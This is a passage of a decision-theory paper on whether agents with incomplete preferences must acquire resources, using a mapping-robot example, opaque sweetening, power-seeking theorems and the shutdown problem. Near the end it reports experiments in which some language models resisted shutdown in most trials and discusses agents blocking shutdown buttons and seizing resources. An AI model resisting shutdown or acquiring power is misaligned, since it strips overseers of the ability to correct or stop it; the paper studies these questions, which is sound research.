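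Binding is less effective if we still judge it by the original two counts. A robot that will split its energy evenly with or without the battery must take the battery, because (7, 7) beats (5, 5). But a robot that can bind itself may also be able to leave the battery and keep the split open. It might then map ten plots, more than the seven it would map with the battery and an even split, so interval dominance does not rule out leaving the battery. The ability to bind itself therefore makes taking the battery required only if the robot will bind itself either way.

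### Petersen's rule

In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents can avoid dominated plans without completing their preferences. The argument builds on Strong Maximality, a choice rule that a different Bradley, Richard Bradley (2015), proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong Maximality removes every option that the agent likes less than some alternative, and then any option that is exactly as good as one already removed. Petersen adds a memory of earlier opportunities, so the agent may follow a plan only if the plan passes this test now and no plan available earlier was better.

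Suppose the robot trades t = (8, 8) for B = (0, 10) and is then offered (7, 7) in exchange for B. Neither B nor (7, 7) beats the other, so the ordinary maximality rule permits the second trade, which would leave the robot worse off on both counts than when it started. Petersen's rule forbids the second trade because the robot could have kept (8, 8).

For agents with precise probabilities, Petersen proves that the rule never leads to a plan that another available plan beats. When the agent is certain of the results of its choices, it can still reach every undominated result. Versions of the proof cover agents that make a new plan at each step and agents that reason backward from their predicted choices. As with resolute choice, the rule requires taking the battery and permits installing the override.

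Petersen also distinguishes between what an agent may do, must do and actually does. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was also permitted to choose the water. Similarly, if a robot installs the override and runs A, it doesn't follow that installing the override was required.

Even when Petersen's rule requires the agent to acquire a resource, the agent may later use that resource in a way that one of its utility functions ranks below declining. Suppose the override also improves the stored program from (8, 8) to (9, 9). Declining is now dominated, so the robot must install the override. But B is still undominated, so at noon the robot may choose it and map no plots, whereas it would have mapped eight if it had declined. A sophisticated robot that compares options by interval dominance may therefore decline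 the improved override.

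## Acquisition costs and gains tied to incomparable options

A robot gains less from a battery it has to drive to than from one beside it. How much cost is acceptable depends on the utility function, so for an agent with a set of functions we need to know whether some positive cost is low enough under all of them. To keep costs separate from later indecision, we again assume that when we evaluate acquisition under a utility function, the agent's later choice maximizes that same function.

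### The common cost limit

Let T be the robot's option set if it declines a resource, and let S(c) be its option set if it acquires the resource at cost c. The cost limit for u is the largest c at which V(S(c), u) is at least V(T, u). The common cost limit is the infimum of these limits over the utility set, which is the highest cost that exceeds none of them.

Suppose that a higher cost always means a lower value. Each admissible utility function then has a cost limit below which acquiring the resource is better and above which it is worse. If the cost is below the lowest of these limits, acquiring is better under every function, so the robot must acquire the resource. If the cost is above the highest limit, acquiring is ruled out. Between the two, acquiring is permitted but not required.

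If fetching the battery uses energy, there may be no range of energy use in which the robot may either fetch it or leave it. Suppose the battery holds 4 units and fetching it uses c units, so the robot ends up with 14 − c units instead of 10. Under any weighted sum of plots and samples, the best score is proportional to the energy available, so the robot must fetch the battery if c is below 4 and leave it if c is above 4.

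Delay is different because utility functions may give it different weights. Suppose the battery adds 4 points under every admissible function, and each function subtracts its own w points per hour of delay, so the net gain after d hours is 4 − wd. Acquiring the battery is at least as good as not acquiring it under every function only if d times the largest w is at most 4. If the admissible values of w are 0.5, 1 and 2, the net gain reaches zero at 8, 4 and 2 hours, respectively. The robot must fetch the battery if the delay is less than 2 hours, may fetch it if the delay is between 2 and 8 hours, and must leave it if the delay is longer.

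If even one admissible utility function gains nothing from the resource, the common cost limit is zero. For example, the spare memory card helps only with mapping. If installing it uses any energy, the robot can collect fewer samples, so the sample count ranks leaving the card above taking it. The plot count may still rank taking it higher, in which case taking it is permitted but no longer required.

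### When a positive limit survives

The common limit can be zero even if every function has a positive limit of its own. A delay of one hour is too long for a function with w = 5, and a delay of one minute is too long for a function with w = 300. If w has no upper bound, every positive delay is too long for some function.

The drill bit that halves the energy needed for each sample is another example. The table shows how much energy the robot, starting with 10 units, could spend on getting the bit.

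| Weight on plots | Highest energy cost |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 |

If the designers say that a plot is worth at most one and a half samples, the weight on plots is at most 0.6 and the common limit is 2.5 units. If they say only that a plot is worth less than two samples, the weight can be anything below two-thirds. Every remaining function has a positive limit, but the limits come arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive cost is acceptable under all of them.

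A finite set of functions avoids this problem because the smallest of finitely many positive limits is positive. An infinite set also avoids it if the functions share a scale, the set is closed and bounded, and the gain varies continuously across the set. The gain then has a minimum, m, which is positive if the gain is positive under every function. If each unit of cost also lowers the score by at most K points under any function, the common limit is at least m/K.

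Including weighted averages in the utility set can also lower the limit. For example, the override lets the robot replace its stored program, t = (8, 8), with (10, 0) or (0, 10). This gains 2 points under both the plot count and the sample count, so if each subtracts a point per hour of delay, the common limit is 2 hours. Under their equal average, however, t scores 8 and each new program scores 5, so admitting that average reduces the common limit to zero. The limit can change because the best plan is chosen separately for each function, even though adding averages cannot change which complete plans dominate others.

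### Paying in risk

Acquiring resources may carry a risk of disaster. Under every non-uniform utility function, some positive risk is acceptable to reach a position that meets the interiority condition, but the maximum acceptable risk varies by function. The following bound gives a level of risk that is acceptable under all of these functions. Its derivation is new, but uses the same shift of probability as Tarsney's proof.

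Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and acquiring resources lets the agent take any lottery it could already produce and shift probability e from any outcome to any other. This requires every such lottery to give each outcome a probability of at least e. Rescale each non-constant utility function so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. Let V be the highest expected utility the agent can get without acquiring. Shifting e from the worst outcome to the best adds exactly e, so the agent can get at least V + e by acquiring.

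Now suppose that acquiring also brings a risk r of ending with the worst outcome and nothing else. The gamble is worth at least (1 − r)(V + e), which is no less than V as long as

r ≤ e/(V + e).

No expected utility can exceed 1, so V + e is at most 1 and the right-hand side is at least e. A risk of up to e is therefore acceptable under every non-constant function. The bad outcome need not be the same for every function. If the bad outcome is a breakdown, a function that ranks another outcome lower allows at least as much risk.

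To check this, suppose a sample, a map and a breakdown are equally likely outcomes for the robot, and acquiring a tool lets it shift 0.1 of probability from any one outcome to any other.

| Utility of sample, map, breakdown | Without the tool | With the tool | Highest acceptable risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 23.1% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 16.7% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 13.0% |

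After rescaling, at least one of the three outcomes scores 0, so V is at most two-thirds, and every non-constant function has a limit of at least 13 percent. The guarantee of 10 percent therefore holds, but it is slightly lower than necessary. If breakdown is the worst outcome under every admissible function, the robot must take a risk below 13 percent, may take one between 13 and 23 percent, and must refuse one above 23 percent.

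Interiority guarantees some positive e. The smaller option set lies inside the larger one and both include their boundaries, so there is a minimum distance between the smaller set and the edge of the larger. A small enough shift of probability from any point in the smaller set therefore stays within the larger set. Inclusion alone does not guarantee a positive e. For example, under the utility function that values only maps, the better drill is not worth even a tiny risk of breakdown.

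The same calculation applies to what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. After rescaling, absolute power is worth 1 under every function, so a risk of up to 1 − V is acceptable. For the robot facing three equally likely outcomes, the common limit is one-third. But if an agent can already bring about some outcome for certain, absolute power adds nothing under a function that ranks this outcome first, so the common limit is zero. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion informally, arguing that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the costs are very high. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where nobody can expect anything close to absolute power and seeking it closes off options such as a quiet private life.

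### Having a resource and pursuing it

V(S, u) − V(T, u) is the value of having a resource under u. Whether to pursue it also depends on what the agent must give up to get it and on the chance of success. If the robot has only a 50 percent chance of finding the battery and uses the energy either way, the most it should use falls from 4 units to 2.

Gallow argues that Bostrom moves without justification from the claim that resources would be useful to have to the claim that pursuing them would be rational, and that the phrase "will be incentivised" hides the gap because it can mean either. Predicting what an agent will do requires the second claim. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because it would gain nothing and delay the delivery.

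Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find resources easy to acquire and so would be more willing to acquire them. Gallow replies that "a cost is something you don't want", so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when the cost is delay, since the penalty for an hour can be arbitrarily large. It is weaker when the agent has to use up some of the same resource it is trying to get. A more capable robot might use 1 unit of energy to fetch the battery where another would use 5, and every weighted sum of plots and samples would then count the trip as a gain.

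### A bonus that comes with one of two options

Getting a resource can also mean giving up another option. Suppose the robot must choose between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10), and choosing A brings one extra plot and one extra sample. This raises A to (11, 1), which is still not better than B under every admissible utility function, so the robot may take it but does not have to.

To beat B under every weighting, the bonus would have to exceed ten plots and ten samples. If a plot is worth between half as much and twice as much as a sample, a bonus of more than three and a third of each is enough. With a smaller bonus, the robot still cannot rank the two options.

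The result changes if the robot doesn't know which option the bonus comes with. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes contains the program for A and which contains the program for B. The bonus comes with the left box whatever is in it, and the robot must choose a box without looking inside.

| Coin | Left box, with the bonus | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (11, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Tails | (1, 11) | (10, 0) |
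| Average | (6, 6) | (5, 5) |

Every weighted sum with weights adding to 1 gives the left box 6 points and the right box 5. The robot must therefore choose the left box, and under every such sum it should give up at most one point to get the bonus. The left box is also better under any other utility function that counts the bonus as an improvement, because it offers the same chances of A and B and adds the bonus to both. Yet however the coin lands, the robot has no preference between the contents of the two boxes.

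Hare (2010) introduced this puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, in *Take the sugar*, with a dollar as the bonus. Hare considered two theories. Under prospectism, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent way of filling in the agent's missing preferences. This amounts to E-admissibility with every such completion admissible, and it requires taking the left box. Under deferentialism, roughly, the agent may use a different completion in each state. The robot could judge by samples if the coin landed heads and by plots if it landed tails. The right box would then score 10 in both states and the left box 1, so deferentialism permits taking either box.

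### The case for permitting either box

Bales and colleagues argue against prospectism. They call an option competitive if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative, and they hold that competitive options are always permissible. Both boxes are competitive. A robot that looked inside would have no preference between them, and it is hard to see why a robot that hasn't looked should have to choose the left box.

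One of Hare's two arguments for the other side is that the bonus counts in favor of the box that has it, while nothing the agent knows counts in favor of the other box. Bales and colleagues reply that we should weigh complete outcomes, not their separate parts. In their example, a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire. A coin toss determined which box got a voucher for a suit shop and which got one for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and the charity has added a suit to each box.

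The person cares most about having both a suit and casual clothes, which only the left box might provide. But if we list the chances of each voucher, the chance of a suit and the dollar as separate reasons, every reason for the left box also favors the right box, and the dollar makes the right box look better. The example shows that adding up parts can give the wrong answer when some are worth more in combination. But a weighted sum of plots and samples has no such interactions, and the utility functions score complete outcomes anyway.

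Hare's other argument compares the puzzle with a game in which a coin decides whether a single box contains A or B, and the agent can take the box with or without the bonus. The agent should obviously take the bonus. The possible results have the same probabilities as in the two-box game, so if only these probabilities matter, the agent should take the bonus there too. Bales and colleagues deny that only the probabilities matter. They also point out that the comparison depends on the coin being fair. If a die decides the contents, so that the box with the bonus contains A only on a six, the bonus is still obviously worth taking in the one-box game, but prospectism permits either choice in the two-box game.

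Suppose p is the probability that A is in the left box. On average, the left box then gives the robot 10p + 1 plots and 11 − 10p samples, and the right box gives it 10 − 10p plots and 10p samples. The left box is better on both counts only if p is between 45 and 55 percent. Bales and colleagues see this sensitivity to the odds as a mismatch between prospectism and the intuition behind it, but the sensitivity has a simple explanation. When p is one-sixth, choosing the left box means accepting a lower chance of A in exchange for a higher chance of B, and the robot's goals include no rate for that exchange. In the one-box game, the robot's choice doesn't affect the chance of either.

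### The case for requiring the bonus

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the opposite verdict. They hold that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances of better outcomes, whichever states those outcomes occur in. Bader (2017) reaches the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*.

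Francis and Gustafsson first question whether we may always defer to the attitudes we would have with more information. Suppose one gamble pays A with a bonus on heads and plain A on tails, and another does the reverse. We should be indifferent between them if we don't know how the coin landed, even though we would not be indifferent if we knew. So it isn't generally safe to adopt an attitude just because we are sure to have it once we know the facts. A defender of deference would have to explain why lacking a preference is an exception.

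Their positive argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that states in which two gambles have the same result can be ignored when comparing them. It also assumes that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, the agent does not mind which one goes with heads and which with tails. For instance, the robot should not mind whether it gets ten plots on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. The following gambles each have three equally likely states.

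| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | nothing |
| G2 | nothing | B | A |
| G3 | B | nothing | A |
| G4 | B | A | nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping "nothing" with A or B. Both A and B are at least as good as nothing on both counts, so the robot should be indifferent at every step, and therefore between G1 and G4. These two have the same result in the third state. Ignoring that state, they differ only in whether A goes with the first state and B with the second, or the reverse. So the robot should not mind which of A and B goes with heads.

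It follows that swapping what the right box holds on heads with what it holds on tails makes no difference. After the swap, the left box offers (11, 1) on heads and the right box offers (10, 0). On tails, the left box offers (1, 11) and the right box offers (0, 10). The left box is better in both states, so the robot should prefer it.

A critic could reject the assumption about comparable outcomes, but Francis and Gustafsson reply that this would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities, even where nothing is incomparable. That seems a lot to give up in order to permit leaving a bonus behind. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, raises a further problem with the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble equally and each additional matchstick equally, is neutral about risk, and has no settled rate of exchange between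 the two. On one coin toss, she would lose or gain four matchsticks, for an average of zero. On another, she would lose two marbles on heads and gain four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. Taken separately, the first toss is worth nothing to her and the second is worth a marble. But in each state she has no preference between the two results, so she may choose the first toss under the principle that competitive options are permissible.

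### Negative Dominance

A harder case arises when no prize on one side is better than any prize on the other, as in the earlier choice between C = (4, 4) and a fair coin toss between A and B. The toss scores one point higher than C under every weighted sum, but the robot prefers neither A nor B to C.

Negative Dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Preferring the left box satisfies this principle because (11, 1) is better than (10, 0), even though the two never occur in the same state. Preferring the toss to C violates it, and exchanging heads and tails does not change that, so an agent could accept the argument for the left box and still refuse to rank the toss above C.

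Lederman presents the problem through a toss that Mira can accept or decline. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She would not prefer either result to what she has, but on average she gains one of each. Lederman argues that she must prefer the toss if she satisfies the independence axiom and values gambles at their average when only one of the two goods varies:

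1. Start with a four-sided die that makes Mira gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles or lose four marbles. This combines two gambles that each average zero, so she should be indifferent between rolling the die and keeping what she has.
2. Now add four marbles to the result that costs her matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that costs her marbles. She should prefer the improved die to what she has.
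3. Two of the four results now include a gain of four marbles, with a loss of either four matchsticks or none. Together they are as good to her as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two results are likewise as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

The improved die is therefore as good as the original toss, and she should prefer the toss to what she has. Lederman (2023) proves the general conflict in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* and shows that it remains when Mira is willing to make some trades, such as giving up one matchstick for a hundred marbles.

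Any agent whose preferences come from expected utility over a set of functions satisfies independence, but whether it violates Negative Dominance depends on which functions are in the set. If all non-decreasing functions of the two counts are admissible, the toss is permitted but not required, because a function that assigns value only to outcomes with at least four of each ranks C higher. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance holds for this set in general. If only weighted sums are admissible, the toss is required.

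Lederman finds it bizarre that someone who is stuck between A, B and C should clearly prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, unless they like coin tosses for their own sake. The pattern is less strange under E-admissibility, which already excludes C when both A and B are available. But Lederman finds this exclusion implausible too, because E-admissibility permits choosing C when the only alternative is A, or when it is B.

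Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about pay. One job offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a fifty-fifty gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly has good reason to prefer the sure offer, because it has more money and more vacation than the gamble does on average, even if they do not prefer it to either of the gamble's prizes.

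Repeating the robot's choice supports their view. Over two days, choosing C yields (8, 8), while tossing each day has a 50 percent chance of yielding (10, 10), which is better on both totals. Negative Dominance therefore no longer rules out a preference for tossing. Over a hundred days, tossing has about a 94 percent chance of beating C on both totals. A robot that refused to rank the toss above C on any single day would need a justification for preferring a hundred tosses.

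Lederman nevertheless shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance if we give up independence. There are then three consistent positions on what the robot should do.

| Position | Left box with the bonus | Toss instead of C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under every weighted sum | Required | Required |
| Stochastic dominance with Negative Dominance | Required | Permitted |
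| Competitive options are always permissible | Permitted | Permitted |

A fourth response is to deny that outcomes can be incomparable. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, develop this response for choices that affect several people. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, since it replaces a 50 percent chance of the artist's life with the same chance of a better one. Yet no outcome of the second lottery seems better than any outcome of the first. If we accept Negative Dominance and want to improve everyone's prospects, we have to give up the claim that the two lives are incomparable.

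Tarsney and colleagues think that people who want to keep incomparability should reject Negative Dominance, especially if they understand an incomplete ranking as indeterminacy between several complete ones. A robot with a set of weighted sums has this kind of incomplete ranking. It should sacrifice up to one point to exchange C for the coin toss, even though it will prefer neither possible result to C's four plots and four samples.

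## Side effects and how finely outcomes are described

Taking a battery can damage something that most of the robot's utility functions give no weight to. Suppose the battery powers a relay station that will pass on eight messages from other machines before the day ends. If the robot takes the battery, none get through. The plot count and sample count don't include messages, but a third admissible function gives half a point for each plot or sample and b points for each message.

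### When the gain covers the damage

We again assume that the robot chooses its plan using the same function we use to value the battery. Taking the battery then raises both the best plot count and the best sample count by 4. Under the third function, the extra energy adds 2 points and the lost messages subtract 8b points, so taking the battery is better if b is below a quarter and worse if b is above it.

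If b is 0.1, the net gains are 4, 4 and 1.2, and the robot must take the battery. If b is 1, the third function scores 7 with the battery and 13 without it, so the robot may leave the battery. The robot may also take the battery, because the other two functions still score higher with it.

More generally, let G(u) be the gain under u when we ignore the damage, let D be the amount of damage, and let d(u) be the weight that u gives to each unit of it. If the damage does not depend on how the robot uses the battery, taking it strongly dominates leaving it exactly when

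G(u) > d(u) × D for every u in U.

A bigger battery can restore dominance. If b is 1, a battery of more than 16 units would be worth the eight messages under the third function. But if b has no upper limit, no battery is big enough for every function, even if the station has only one message left to send.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar condition in their model of an agent that gathers resources from separate regions. If the difference between a region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent, and the region's resources would raise the score it can achieve elsewhere by more than Δ, then every optimal strategy includes gathering them. For the relay station, Δ is 8b. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful agent would probably find Earth worth the effort, since each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about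 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. These figures help us estimate the gain, but the condition also depends on how much the agent values what it would destroy.

An agent may still interfere with a region that its utility function values. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, the agent wants bits set to 1 and gives each region its own weight. In a region it values, it turns the 0s into 1s or burns them for energy, leaving at most one 0. It may also burn a 1 in a low-weight region to create a 1 in a higher-weight one. Similarly, an agent whose utility function counts messages might strip a quiet relay station to power a busy one.

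### Gallow's two propositions

Gallow considers an agent that might have any desires. A world here is a way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the model includes. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if the agent chooses act A, and let D(W) be a number that measures how well W satisfies the agent's desires. D serves as the utility function.

Proposition 1 is the result mentioned earlier, that if two acts A and B have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor each over the other. To prove it, pick a set X of worlds that is more probable under A than under B. Such a set exists because the two probability distributions differ. Give every world in X the value x and every other world a lower value y. Then

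E(A, D) − E(B, D) = (x − y) × [P_A(X) − P_B(X)] > 0.

The worlds outside X are more probable under B, so giving them the higher value instead makes B better.

Suppose the relay station is certain to fail if the robot takes the battery and has a 10 percent chance of failing if the robot leaves it. If utility is 1 when the station fails and 0 otherwise, taking the battery has an expected utility 0.9 higher than leaving it. Reversing these utilities makes leaving the battery better by 0.9.

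Proposition 2 requires that each world include which act the agent chose, so that no world is possible under two different acts. Gallow calls such decisions grand-world decisions. In any grand-world decision, for any given act, infinitely many desires make that act better than all the others. If every world in which the agent chooses act A has value x, and every other world has a lower value y, then A has expected utility x and every other act has expected utility y.

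When worlds are described in less detail, there can be acts that no desires make strictly best. Gallow imagines an agent that can bring about any world for certain, or choose an act that might lead to any of them. No desires make the uncertain act better than every certain one, because its expected utility is an average of theirs. If the description of each world also includes the agent's choice, the agent may prefer the uncertain act because it would rather not know what the future will bring.

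If a robot compares complete plans and every utility function is admissible, every plan is already maximal by Proposition 1. E-admissibility is stricter because it requires a single admissible function under which the act is best. Proposition 2 shows that every act has such a function if outcomes are described finely enough to include the act and the history that led to the result.

### What coarse outcomes assume

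Coarse outcomes leave out how a result came about. The outcomes in the basic case of the free battery were coarse because they recorded only the numbers of plots and samples. The next table shows how two functions score three histories. One counts plots, and the other values only leaving the station alone.

| History | Plot count | Station left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the battery, map ten plots | 10 | 1 |
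| Take the battery, map ten plots, keep four units unspent | 10 | 0 |
| Take the battery, map fourteen plots | 14 | 0 |

A coarse description treats the first two histories as the same outcome, so the robot with the battery can still do everything it could do before. If a finer description distinguishes them, taking the battery removes the option of mapping ten plots without having touched the station, and neither option set then contains the other.

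For this reason, the argument that extra options never lower the best achievable score fails. Under the function in the last column, the best score is 1 if the robot leaves the battery and 0 if it takes it, whatever the battery's size. So if U contains every function of fine outcomes, acquiring never dominates declining, even when the robot will settle on one function before making its later choice. Declining never dominates acquiring either, because another function gives a score of 1 only if the robot takes the battery, so acquiring is always permitted but never required.

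Using coarse outcomes is equivalent to admitting only functions of the form

u(history) = v(result),

where v gives every history with the same result the same score. This looks like a choice about how much detail to include, but it rules out every goal that depends on how the robot gets its results.

Two early models made assumptions of this kind. Benson-Tilsen and Soares score only the regions' final states, so how the agent reached them doesn't affect the score. Their regions can affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. If the relay station were in one region and the machines waiting for its messages were in another, draining the station could not harm those machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic, because the physical world has no such boundaries.

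*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The value of a policy depends on which states it visits and when. The route to a state therefore matters only through the other states along it, and two actions that lead to the same state have the same value from then on. A modeler can make other differences between routes matter by splitting a state in two, for example into "charged, station working" and "charged, station dead".

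How a modeler divides the states can affect the conclusions. Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions, in a sense that involves swapping rewards between states, favor keeping options open over entering a single shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, even if the agent only counts sheep there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike, but then we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states. Unanimity is less sensitive to such divisions, because one function that favors shutdown is enough to break it, and splitting the shutdown state into a thousand parts doesn't remove that function.

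Gallow argues that outcomes should be described finely because real agents face grand-world decisions. Suppose an agent wants above all to calculate the digits of π and could take a break to turn humanity's atoms to other uses. When we ask how likely it is to do this, we should not assume away the possibility that it would rather keep calculating. The example is a persuasive reason to include the time that acquisition takes, which is an ordinary drawback. It gives less reason to think that a real agent would care about an act apart from everything the act brings about. Proposition 2 does not depend on this distinction, because it applies whenever the description is detailed enough that no two acts can lead to the same world.

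### Histories that include a request

A more recent debate about shutting down artificial agents also depends on how much of the history an outcome includes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. He assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did in such situations. This assumption and five more familiar ones, such as transitive preferences and planning by backward induction, imply that an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed.

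*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) adds an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. With no request, an agent might not care whether it pressed the button or blocked it. But if it cares about respecting human preferences, then after a request it probably will care whether it complies or blocks the button. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when told to.

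The request may also be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, which gives even an agent with no interest in obedience a reason to stop. The request has this effect by changing the agent's probabilities, so the agent can remain indifferent about the button.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise be disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, a claim that itself needs a defense. Neither argument establishes what a particular agent values, but Thorstad is right that the indifference is a substantial assumption about the agent's goals. If the station's owner asks the robot to leave the battery, and one admissible function deducts enough points for ignoring the request, the robot may leave it even if none of its functions gives any weight to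 the messages.

### Which functions the evidence rules out

The best reply to Gallow is that the maximality rule predicts nothing if every function of fine outcomes is admissible. It then permits the robot to take the battery, leave it, drive in circles or throw away all its energy, so the result tells us nothing about acquisition in particular. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Alex Turner, lead author on the paper about optimal policies, pointed out that humanity trivially maximizes a function that scores 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did and 0 otherwise. He did not think such functions were a good way to specify what agents want.

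The useful question is therefore which functions the evidence about an agent allows us to exclude. We do not have to choose between coarse outcomes and no restrictions at all. Suppose every admissible function has the form

u(history) = v(result) + k(history),

where k lies between 0 and K. The first term scores the result, and the second allows the agent to care, up to a limit, about how it came about. The best score with the resource is at least V(S, v), and the best score without it is at most V(T, v) + K, where S and T contain only coarse results. So acquiring strongly dominates declining if

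V(S, v) − V(T, v) > K for every admissible v.

Coarse outcomes are the case where K is 0, and Gallow's result applies when K has no limit. The battery is worth at least 2 points to the robot under every weighted sum of plots and samples whose weights add to 1. If we know that the robot's concern for how it gets its energy is never worth more than 1.5 points, it must take the battery.

It can be hard to learn such a limit from the agent's behavior. If the robot takes the battery from one station, this shows only that taking it was at least as good as leaving it under at least one admissible function. Leaving it may have been far better under another. Instructions from the designers that specify how much damage is acceptable are better evidence, as is a long record in which the robot never leaves a battery behind.

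Evidence from training is also limited because an agent may meet situations unlike any it was trained on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behavior in the states it visited in training. This leaves its rewards in all other states unrestricted. Thorstad considers this implausible for today's leading systems, which learn general features of situations. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes. If Thorstad is right, evidence from training can rule out many reward functions that treat familiar and unfamiliar cases in unrelated ways, although systems still perform imperfectly in new situations.

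Experiments can also show that a model of an agent omits something that affects its choices. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Someone who described the task without the instructions would therefore predict the behavior of most of these models badly. But the experiments do not show whether the instructions changed the models' goals or only their understanding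 of the task.

Tarsney accepts that if an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action, we can never be certain that it will take that action. Tarsney also notes that an agent arguably can't bring about any outcome for certain if we describe outcomes finely enough. An agent that has taken the battery can no longer bring about a history in which it never did.

### When others react to what an agent holds

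Even if outcomes are coarse and every utility function ranks more plots and samples higher, taking a resource can leave an agent worse off because of how others respond. Suppose a depot gives 6 units of energy to any robot that arrives with 10 or fewer. If a robot with 10 units takes a 4-unit battery on the way, it arrives with 14 and gets nothing, but if it leaves the battery, it ends up with 16. Taking the battery is therefore ruled out, unless the robot can discard or hide it before the depot checks.

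The economist Thomas Schelling described real cases of this kind in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that money, strength and skill are not always advantages to a negotiator. For example, a government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would refuse it if it could control its own resources.

Schelling's main example is about losing an option. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would pay more if necessary, so a refusal is not convincing. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would now pay more than $21,000 in total, and so would walk away. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer saves up to $4,000.

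If the seller's behavior were fixed, the bet could only hurt the buyer, since it makes some purchases more expensive and none cheaper. It helps because the seller sees it and lowers the price. A buyer's agent who is authorized to spend $16,000 and can't contact the board for more has the same advantage. Schelling describes a similar tactic in wage negotiations, where union officials may stir up their members until the officials can't accept a low offer.

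These tactics can fail. The seller might pay the third person to cancel the bet, or might commit to a price of $19,000 first. If both sides commit before hearing from each other, there is no sale. A buyer with several admissible utility functions may therefore have no settled preference about making the bet. Making it could be better under a function that gives the most weight to money, but worse under one that gives so much weight to getting the house that even a small risk of losing the sale outweighs the possible savings.

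In Schelling's example, the buyer changes the terms of a negotiation. Aumann and Peleg (1974) showed in *A note on Gale's example* that a trader can gain by destroying goods even without negotiating, when both sides trade at the market price. Their example is the earlier case of Alice and Bob. Wikipedia's *Throw away paradox* traces the idea to a similar paradox by David Gale.

To see how this works, suppose that Alice and Bob both choose what to buy by maximizing

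u(x, y) = −1/x² − 1/y²,

where x is the amount of Alice's good and y the amount of Bob's. This function reproduces the numbers in the example. Both traders want a balanced mixture, so a large surplus of one good makes it very cheap. If Alice brings a units to market and Bob brings 10, the price of her good in units of his is (10/a)³.

| Alice's initial holding | Price of her good | Alice's final bundle | Bob's final bundle |
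|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | (4, 2) | (16, 8) |
| 15 | 0.30 | (4.6, 3.1) | (10.4, 6.9) |
| 10 | 1 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 5 | 8 | (4, 8) | (1, 2) |

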